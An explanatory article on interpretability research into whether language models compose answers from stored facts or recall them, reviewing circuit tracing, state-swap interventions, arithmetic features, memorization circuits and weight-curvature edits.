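# Is the model computing or recalling? Checking circuit explanations of language models against their training data

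## What it means for a model to recall or to compute

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. Researchers have produced step-by-step accounts of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, arrive at particular answers. Some of these accounts include intermediate steps. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one model appears to first identify the state as Texas and then name Austin. But the answer may have been in the training text, and the model may instead be reproducing a passage or using a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin" that skips Texas.

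The difference between recalling and computing has practical consequences. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that if a model stores a complex fact separately from the simpler facts behind it, correcting the simpler facts will not correct the complex one. They also note that steps inside the network are harder to monitor than steps the model writes out.

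### How a language model produces a word

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error, the next-token loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions in the text. Often the earlier words do not settle what follows. For example, the next word after "Anna's mother's" could be "birthplace" or "employer" or any other relation (adapted from Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*). The loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so an answer the model has stored lowers it as much as one it works out, if both get the same probability.

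Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as having different jobs. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately, and often does the work of retrieving facts. Both parts add their output to a running total:

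vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular prompt, whereas its parameters stay fixed once training ends. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. In a standard transformer, each layer runs once per pass, in order, which affects how the model combines facts.

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to a recognizable concept, such as the color blue. Barez and colleagues also require that raising or lowering the feature shift the model's output where that concept is concerned. A circuit is a set of model components and the causal links between them that explains a behavior. Researchers look for circuits by intervention, changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024),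 for example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues ran the open model Llama3-8B on "226 − 68 =" while replacing one component's activation with its activation from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose. By their measure, the circuit they assembled this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such problems.

### A scale from reciting to calculating

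Retrieval here means producing an output from a stored passage or association, without building it from separately stored parts. Composition means producing an output by combining separately stored facts or operations through intermediate results. The mechanisms form more of a scale than two distinct categories, and it is useful to distinguish four levels on it.

The lowest level is reciting a passage. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for this by splitting a training passage in two, prompting the model with the first part, and checking whether it generates the rest exactly. A model can also learn what a passage says without learning its wording, and then answer questions about it in other words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and found that the conditions that favor exact reproduction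 may differ from those that favor learning the facts. Surprisingly, training on bare lists of the facts improved question answering least.

The next level above recitation is a stored association between a question and its answer. Yang and colleagues use the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year, 1984, is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item in a two-step question. A model can give the right answer without using 1984 if "Scarlett Johansson" often appeared near "United States" in its training data, or if it tends to output "United States" whenever a sentence calls for a country. A stored association that gives the right answer while skipping the intermediate step is a shortcut, and it counts as retrieval, as recitation does.

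A model that instead looks up the birth year, and then the host country for that year, is combining small stored facts. At the top of the scale, the model applies a general procedure that works on new inputs, just as a child who has learned column addition can add numbers they have never added before.

Arithmetic falls between these levels. Nikankin and colleagues found that the four models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a store of memorized sums or a single algorithm. Individual units inside the MLPs, called neurons, respond to simple numerical patterns; one is active on subtractions whose result falls between 150 and 180. Each such neuron slightly raises the matching answers, and together these small increases make the right answer score highest. About 200 neurons per layer, some 1.5% of the total, were enough for this to work. The model stores the rules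 but combines their effects as it answers, so this mechanism is more than fact lookup but somewhat short of a general procedure.

Not everyone would call composition "reasoning". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on intermediate results. A fixed two-step lookup inside one forward pass does not meet that standard. Saying that a model composed an answer is a weaker claim than saying it reasoned, and is easier to check.

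The claim also involves retrieval. The model must use one stored association to get from Scarlett Johansson to 1984 and another to get from 1984 to the United States. It builds only the connection between them when the question arrives. Even a single lookup may divide further. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes one-layer transformers trained on invented facts. The vector for each name held a blend of all the facts about it, and the MLP selected the one the question asked for. The same MLP, left unchanged, worked on entirely new facts once the name vectors were reset to suit them. So the facts were stored in the vectors, and the selection mechanism was general. These were toy models, with only preliminary experiments on full-size ones, but either way, "the model computed the answer" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which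 steps are stored and which are built.

### A worked example: cities and states

Suppose a model has to answer questions that each name one of 1,000 cities and ask for one fact about that city's state. There are 50 states and 10 facts about each, such as its capital, governor and official bird.

The model could store the answers directly, with one entry for each pairing of a city and a type of fact. That takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 entries. Or it could store which state each city is in and, separately, the facts about each state. That takes 1,000 + (50 × 10) = 1,500 entries, but every answer requires two lookups. With C cities, S states and F facts per state, the first method takes C × F entries and the second takes C + S × F.

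The route through the state saves entries because every fact about a state reuses the same step to that state. With only one fact per state, the direct table would need 1,000 entries and the route through the state 1,050. Each further fact adds another 1,000 entries to the direct table but only 50 to the other route.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, made this kind of comparison in bits, for invented people with relations such as "mother" and "boss". With N people and R relations, a table of all two-step answers takes about N × R² × log N bits, while the underlying facts take N × R × log N, which is smaller by a factor of R. A standard transformer cannot get the full saving, because by the time its early layers have found Bob's boss, the computation has already passed the layers that hold the facts about that person.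 The later layers therefore need their own copy. When Johnston and colleagues measured how much their small models could store, storing the facts twice fitted the results better than the alternatives. In the city example, a second copy of the 500 state facts would bring the total to 2,000 entries, a fifth of the direct table.

A model will not necessarily find the economical solution. Johnston and colleagues got small models to memorize each two-step answer separately by training them on a variant with only four relations per person and ten two-step questions for every simple one. These models never answered a new question correctly, although they would have performed better by composing. The researchers think this probably happened because the memorized answers filled the models' capacity, so the models could make room for the simple facts only by losing answers they already got right.

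### Why a correct answer does not settle it

The direct table and the route through the state give the same output for each of the 10,000 questions, so we can't tell which one the model uses from a perfect score on questions from the training set.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on single facts and on some of the two-step questions that follow from them, and observed it change from recalling answers to computing them. By about 14,000 training steps it answered over 99% of the training examples correctly, but its accuracy on held-out two-step questions had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy approached 100%. Inside the model, the causal link from the bridge entity to the answer grew from very weak to strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model at first mostly went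 directly from question to answer, and later shifted to a circuit that needs to store fewer facts.

Models trained on ordinary text show a similar mixture. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for the intermediate item in the activations of a small Llama 3 model when its final answer was right. For "give the opposite of this word, in Spanish", the English opposite appeared clearly before the Spanish word. For "give the birth year of this film's director", the director hardly ever appeared. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether an intermediate item was visible (r² = 0.22). An item may still be there even if a method fails to detect it. Johnston and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the intermediate person out of their models' activations, and the classifiers did no better on models that composed than on models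 that had memorized.

### Three questions that often get merged

Disputes over recall and computation tend to mix up three questions:

- Which mechanism ran on this prompt?
- Was the output text in the training data?
- Which training data gave rise to the mechanism?

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, consider a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. That sequence may well be in the training text, but a model that has learned to count can produce it without having seen it. They also imagine a German speaker and an English speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, and so relies less on memory to recite it. Following this reasoning, they say a model has memorized a string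 when it predicts the string better than it ever could have by training on everything else. A model can also write a sentence that nobody has written before and still use a shortcut to fill in the last word.

Knowing the mechanism is also not enough to identify the training data that produced it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers that reuse the same layers, which lets the model use a fact in either step of a two-step question. Long training on sparse examples and shorter training on plentiful ones produced the same circuit, which passes through the bridge entity. When the researchers added extra examples for the second step only, the model still learned to answer unseen questions well, but it did not reach its answers through a correctly recovered bridge entity. Finding the responsible data requires separate methods, such as retraining without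 certain documents or estimating their effect with influence functions, which use gradients.

### What each explanation predicts

The two ways of storing the city facts behave alike on familiar questions and differ under other conditions.

| Check | Direct city-to-fact table | Route through the state |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state in the model's activations with another state | Answer stays the same | Answer switches to the other state's fact |
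| Ask for a city–fact pairing that never occurred in training | Model can only guess | Model can answer, if both smaller facts are usable |
| Remove all text that pairs the city with the fact, then retrain | Answer disappears | Answer survives |
| Remove all text that places the city in its state, then retrain | Answer survives | All ten answers about that city disappear |

Removing a single state fact from the training data also distinguishes computing from recalling. A model that goes through the state loses the answer for every city there, 20 on average, whereas a direct table holds those 20 answers independently. Such removals are hard to do cleanly in real text, because a page that mentions Dallas and Austin together very often mentions Texas too.

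The condition "if both smaller facts are usable" is hard to meet. Johnston and colleagues found that their composing models could answer a new two-step question only when each of its facts had appeared, in the same position, in some other two-step question. Zhang and Chen report that an ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training, although the training set contained every fact involved. Large models have a milder form of the problem. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written-out reasoning switched off. The models combined two facts correctly every time when the prompt supplied them, but only 37–64% of the time when the facts had to come from memory, even though each model had answered both single-fact questions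 correctly. A wrong answer to a new question is therefore weak evidence that a model never composes.

A model may also use both methods, looking up the answer directly for famous cities and going through the state for the rest. It can even use both for a single city, in which case replacing the state would shift the output only part of the way toward the new state's answer.

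## What tracing and intervening on a circuit can show

To replace Texas with California inside a model, researchers must first find the activations that represent Texas. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for them without guessing beforehand which intermediate steps the model takes. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The question about Dallas is the paper's introductory example.

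### How to build an attribution graph

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes a network hard to read directly. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with a much larger number of features, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

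imitated MLP output at layer L = sum, over all features in layers up to L, of (the feature's activation × its output vector for layer L)

Training minimizes the squared difference between this sum and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it fails to capture a fair amount of what the MLPs do.

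The researchers next substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, which gives a "replacement model". For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, which left out tokens that the original predicted easily. That is too unreliable for explaining a single answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each position drew on each earlier one), and use the same patterns in the replacement. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever part of each MLP output the transcoder missed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models arrive at the output in the same way.

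Fixing the attention patterns, along with some scaling factors, makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The strength of each link in the graph is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the links coming into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning removes the nodes that matter little to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained. A person then looks at texts on which each remaining feature is active, labels the feature, and groups features with similar roles, for example under "Texas". Labeling and grouping take judgment, and another person might draw the groups differently.

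The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it is based on a stand-in. To test it, the researchers suppress or add a group of features in the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the model memorized this ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

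In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote naming a capital city. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive links from Dallas features to Austin features, which bypass the Texas features. They conclude that the model does genuine two-step reasoning on this prompt alongside a shortcut.

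They then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model output something other than a capital.

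The interventions nearly guarantee some of these results because they keep the attention patterns fixed and override the model's MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, under those conditions, a direct link in the graph is nearly forced to reappear in the experiment. So the weakening of Texas when Dallas is suppressed may add little evidence. Effects further along the chain are more informative, and the words the model outputs are the most informative.

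In the last test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group of California features. They then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

### What the swap excludes, and what it leaves open

The results of the suppression tests could simply reflect general damage, since damaging any important part of a network will spoil its answer. General damage is a less plausible explanation for the swap, which produces a specific new answer that the researchers could predict.

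The intervention shows that the Texas features affect the answer and don't just activate near the word "Dallas". It also shows that the model can reach an answer without a stored sentence about Dallas. The prompt still contained "Dallas" when the model output "Sacramento", and no stored sentence about Dallas would end that way. The model must therefore have a link from California to Sacramento that it can use in a sentence about a city in Texas.

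That link is itself a stored fact, as in any composed answer. The swap does not test the first step, from Dallas to Texas, because it overwrites the Texas features after the model has activated them. The evidence for that step comes from the graph and from suppressing the Dallas features.

Swapping Texas for California also leaves the direct path from Dallas to Austin in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austin normally gets 5 points of support directly from Dallas and 3 through Texas. A swap at ordinary strength moves the 3 points to Sacramento, and Austin still wins by 5 to 3. If the researchers inject California at twice its ordinary strength, Sacramento wins by 6 to 5, even though the direct path supplied most of the support for the original answer. Strong injections are common in this work. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to push suppressed features to negative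 values, and add new ones at well above their typical activation, before the output changes. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only in part. A successful swap therefore shows that the path through the state can determine the answer, but not how much it contributed before the intervention. Finding that out would take a swap at ordinary strength, or a test that blocks only the direct path.

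A swap cannot show whether the sentence was in the training data. This swap also used a famous city and two large states. New questions could test whether the model would use the same steps for a pairing that was never answered in its training data.

### The same test on other models

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku, which is a closed model, but they have found much the same thing in open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released software for the procedure and used it on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model (two of the four authors had also worked on the original papers). When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10, Austin's probability fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and Sacramento led with 0.303. A joint review of such replications by researchers from five organizations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) reports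 that this model's graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, which may account for some of Austin's remaining probability.

One pair of states could be a lucky choice, so Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states in Gemma-2 2B. They also let the attention patterns change, which removes one source of built-in agreement. Their swaps redirected the model to the intended capital in 72.8% of cases. Swapping random features, matched to the real ones in number and layer, did so in 0.7% of cases, and swapping features picked only for their large influence on the output did so in 4.2%. The same procedure worked in 77.8% of cases for fictional characters and their authors, but only 41.7% for products and the founders of the companies that make them, and 18.9% for paintings and their painters'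 first names.

For the 72.8% figure, Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if changing the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these worked. Some of the successes therefore include direct changes to features for the capital, which is the answer. The figure is good evidence that the features are labeled correctly, but weaker evidence that the state is the step that determines the answer.

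Another worry is that the Texas step comes from the transcoder, not the model. Two studies avoid transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas prompt through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that reads likely words from a model's intermediate vectors, and applies it to Gemma-3-4B-it. At the position of the word "Dallas", "Texas" was readable from layer 7 of 34, and replacing it there with "California" gave "Sacramento". The same replacement at another position made the model name a state instead of a capital. So the state has to be in place early enough, and at the right word,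 for the later step to use it.

Together, these results are strong evidence that language models of several families can answer this question by way of the state. The results all come from variations on one very well-known example.

### Stored pieces in a sum

Addition shows more clearly how retrieval and composition fit together. Haiku adds two numbers below 100 without error, which a model could in principle do by storing all 10,000 sums. When Lindsey and colleagues traced "36+59=", they found two main paths instead. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, with a feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leading to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the rough size and the last digit give 95.

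The feature for 6 and 9 is a table entry, much like what a child memorizes before learning to add longer numbers. A table for last digits needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues also give a reason why some such entry has to exist. A feature's input, before the cutoff that decides whether it is active, is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Writing f(a, b) for that input, it follows that

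f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature that detects a sum in one step adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which do not make 5, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which entries for particular pairs of digits can provide.

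Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. If the model had only been recalling "36+59=95", there would be no reason to expect only one digit to change. The match with 9 + 9 may be partly luck, however. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

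A model's explanation of how it got an answer can't replace this kind of test. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure.

### One table entry in many texts

The strongest evidence in this case against the recall of a single text is that the 6-and-9 feature is also active in other kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, where the model had to predict that an observation starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959 = 1995, although the reference doesn't show this sum.

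To check the citation example, researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digits of 6 + 9 = 15 and 9 + 9 = 18. A feature tied to one memorized line of arithmetic would not be active in a table of observation times or control the last digit of a citation's year.

The evidence applies to the addition step, not to every answer that uses it. The sample texts came from public datasets, and the model may have trained on some of them, so it could have memorized a reference's year as well as having a way to compute it. To compute the year, the model must also detect that addition is needed and find the year to add to. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does so.

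The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. On "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 push the model toward outputting "9", but when other features signal that a multiplication remains, the 4 + 5 features also contribute to the steps that lead to 27.

It is less certain that the 6-and-9 feature is a table entry. The joint review reports evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix-like shape and add them by trigonometry. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into many separate features, one for each combination of inputs, which would then look like a table. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, supports this possibility. It traces how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a task for which earlier researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. They had found neurons that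 favored later years over earlier ones across many starting years. Goodfire's transcoder also produced readable features, but one of them contributed only when the starting year fell between 1706 and 1714. The interventions on 36+59 show that the last digits have their own causal path, but not whether that path is a list of entries or a smooth operation that the transcoder has cut into pieces.

### When the graph has no middle step

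The method behind the Dallas graph cannot yet sort prompts into those with an intermediate step and those without. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases, which include the Dallas graph and an apparent instance of planning a rhyme, as successes and a biased sample. The cases show that a mechanism exists in this model, but not how often it operates.

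Sometimes the middle step is missing because it lies in the attention patterns, which the procedure copies from the original model without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the text after the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Such a graph is equally compatible with recall and calculation.

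The transcoder can also leave out a step that the model performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network built by hand to check whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons and its second combines them, so the true circuit is known to have two steps. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features picked out combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table.

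The training penalty favors this outcome. The penalty for one active feature that writes to N layers grows roughly with the square root of N, while the penalty for separate features in each of those layers grows roughly with N. Real models have far more than 16 possible inputs, so a table may not be feasible for them. Still, this kind of transcoder can make a model that composes look like one that retrieves, so a graph without an intermediate step is poor evidence of memorization. If a graph does show an intermediate step and interventions on the original model confirm it, that is much better evidence of composition.

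The same researchers found a real case where the choice of transcoder changes the conclusion. Gemma-2 2B can recite the MIT License, a standard software license, and they asked why it produces "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph looked like pure memorization. With separate transcoders for each layer, it showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, plus some links specific to the license. Suppressing the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license they had made up. This favors the second graph, at least for the verb's form. However, nobody knows the true circuit for this sentence, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder could be right.

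## Whether recall leaves a recognizable trace inside the model

The graphs for the MIT License would be easier to interpret if recall had a known internal signature, such as particular layers, attention heads or patterns of activity. Investigators could then look for it in any new circuit. A useful signature would appear when a model retrieves an answer but not when it composes one. Researchers have searched for one in circuits, weights and activations, mostly by comparing two groups of texts or questions they had sorted beforehand.

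### Circuits for reciting a passage

Reciting training text word for word is the clearest kind of recall. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, 2025) looked for the circuits behind it in GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model. They took about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts from the model's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and kept the 4,047 excerpts whose next 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the memorized text, which showed where the recitation starts or fails.

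They studied starting a recitation separately from continuing one. For starting, they took a prompt that just failed to set off a recitation and paired it with a similar, unmemorized prompt that did lead to the same next token. For continuing, they gave one prompt two last words, the memorized word and the one the model preferred. For example, the model continues "a Pakistani field" with the memorized "hockey", but continues "a Pakistani politician" with "who". They used gradients to estimate how much each link between components mattered, then searched for the smallest set of links that kept at least 85% of the full model's performance on the task.

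The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 links, or 0.43% of the model, and the circuit for continuing one had 14, or 0.04%. Random sets of links had almost no effect. Disrupting the 141 links also stopped recitations already under way, cutting the rate at which the model chose the memorized token from 97% to about 13%. The 14 links had much less influence on whether a recitation started.

Stopping a recitation was easier than causing one. On web pages, disrupting the 14-link circuit reduced the rate of memorized tokens from about 90% to under 5%, but using the circuit to return the model to a memorized passage raised the rate only from 5% to 24%. Earlier work had found memorized passages hard to alter. Lasy and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if a small trigger controls when the model recites, while the passage is stored diffusely across the network. This is a hypothesis,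 as they located only the possible trigger.

However, a small circuit doesn't show that the model is recalling. The circuit's size depends on how the researchers score it. When they used the memorized token's score alone, instead of its lead over the model's preferred token, the circuit for starting grew to 6–12% of the model. The pairs for continuing also differ only in their last word, so the 14 links may mostly carry that word forward, which a model must do with any text. The researchers suspect that their interventions stop recitation by promoting other words, not by acting on memory in particular.

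*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 open models from six families and also found no common layout. When the researchers added noise to the first layer, later layers partly removed it, but they removed less when the text was memorized. The researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time while the models recited. A few heads mattered for nearly every kind of text, but the layers that held the important heads differed between families, and the researchers concluded that no universal memorization structure exists. They ranked the heads only on memorized text, so even the widely shared ones may be needed for producing any text, memorized or not.

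### Memorized answers that use the general circuit

A model can also memorize an answer without memorizing a passage. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one small transformer to add four-digit numbers and another to answer two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In each training set, 5% of the answers were wrong at random. No rule produces these wrong answers, so a model that gives them must have memorized them.

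Both models learned nearly all the wrong answers and still answered new questions correctly. The addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum even for problems whose training answers were wrong, and it began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, recall came first and computation later.

Memorizing the wrong answers did not stop the calculation. At layer 2 of the addition model, the researchers could read the correct first digit from the activations for about half of the corrupted problems, and the memorized digit for only about 10%. By layer 3, they could read the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%. In the two-step model, the circuit for answering new questions seemed to be part of the circuit that produced memorized answers.

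The researchers then removed the bridge entity, Adam's mentor in this example, from the two-step model's activations. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong name, even though recalling that name does not require identifying the mentor. The removal harmed correct answers to new questions more.

This weakens one test of a circuit, because the model may have memorized an answer even if suppressing an intermediate step spoils it. Swapping the step, as with Texas and California, is a better test because the new answer can be predicted from a rule, unlike a wrong name assigned at random.

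Individual neurons can be just as misleading. The addition model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, though the correct sum is 7564. Before the model memorized this answer, one influential neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards the neuron kept roughly the same pattern, but its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Someone who labeled the neuron by its usual activity would describe it as doing general arithmetic and miss its role in the memorized answer.

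These were tiny models trained on a single task, and the memorized answers were exceptions to a rule the models had already learned. A correct answer memorized before the model has learned any rule could look quite different inside the model.

### Sorting weights by loss curvature

Researchers at Goodfire looked for a signature in the model's weights, the parameters that multiply its activations. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Near a minimum, moving a distance d in some direction (a particular combination of changes to the weights) raises the loss by about

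½ × curvature × d²

If the curvature is 100, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. If it is 1, the same move adds only 0.005.

For a single memorized passage, some directions are sharply curved, because a small change along them alters the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other passage depends on, and a curvature of 1 in a direction they all share. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature is 0.1 in each unshared direction and 1 in the shared one. Directions that matter to only one passage therefore look flat over a large body of text.

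The exact curvature of a large model is too costly to compute, so the researchers approximated it for one weight matrix at a time. They collected two averages over about 20 million tokens: A, which records how the activations entering the matrix vary together, and G, which does the same for the gradients at its output. Each has a set of principal directions, v for A and u for G, with strengths μ and λ. The weight matrix W is then a sum of components:

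W = sum over all i and j of C(i, j) × u(i) × v(j)ᵀ

C(i, j) is the amount of component (i, j) in W, and λ(i) × μ(j) is its approximate curvature. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data.

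The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. For memorized historical quotations, the figure was 16.1%. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
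| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The drop in mathematics came largely from arithmetic errors. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use. Haiku's stored entry for 6 + 9, which many sums share, would fit either explanation.

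Facts showed a similar pattern. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarer relations in the test, fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed, even though both tasks are recall. The method therefore seems to sort weights by how widely the model uses them, not by whether the model is recalling or computing. This means the edit can spare very common facts along with general skills, and remove unusual calculations along with memorized passages.

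The difference is also too small to classify a single answer. At the layer 22 MLP, the flattest half of the directions was on average 23% more active on memorized text than on other text.

### A single direction for reasoning and recall

The simplest signature would be one number that is high when a model reasons and low when it recalls. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report something close to this in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They took each model's activations at the last token of a question, just before it answers, and subtracted one average from another:

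direction = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions

The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems, and the memory questions included factual trivia. GPT-4o scored each question in a large mixed benchmark from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needed. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with that score.

Moving the activations along the direction also changed the models' accuracy. Hong and colleagues pushed toward reasoning on reasoning questions and toward memory on the others, with a strength tuned in advance. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, though many of the other gains were only one or two percentage points. Pushing away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on a set of mathematics problems with altered numbers than on the well-known originals.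 The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly memorized the originals.

So the direction affects how well the models answer. But the labels describe what a question seems to need, not how the model answered it. A model can recall the answer to a famous mathematics problem instead of working it out. Hong and colleagues give the capital of the United States as an example of a memory question. The Dallas question also asks for a capital, yet several models can answer it in two steps.

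The direction may also reflect the topic. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the comparison in Qwen3-0.6B with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the words in each question scored 0.99.

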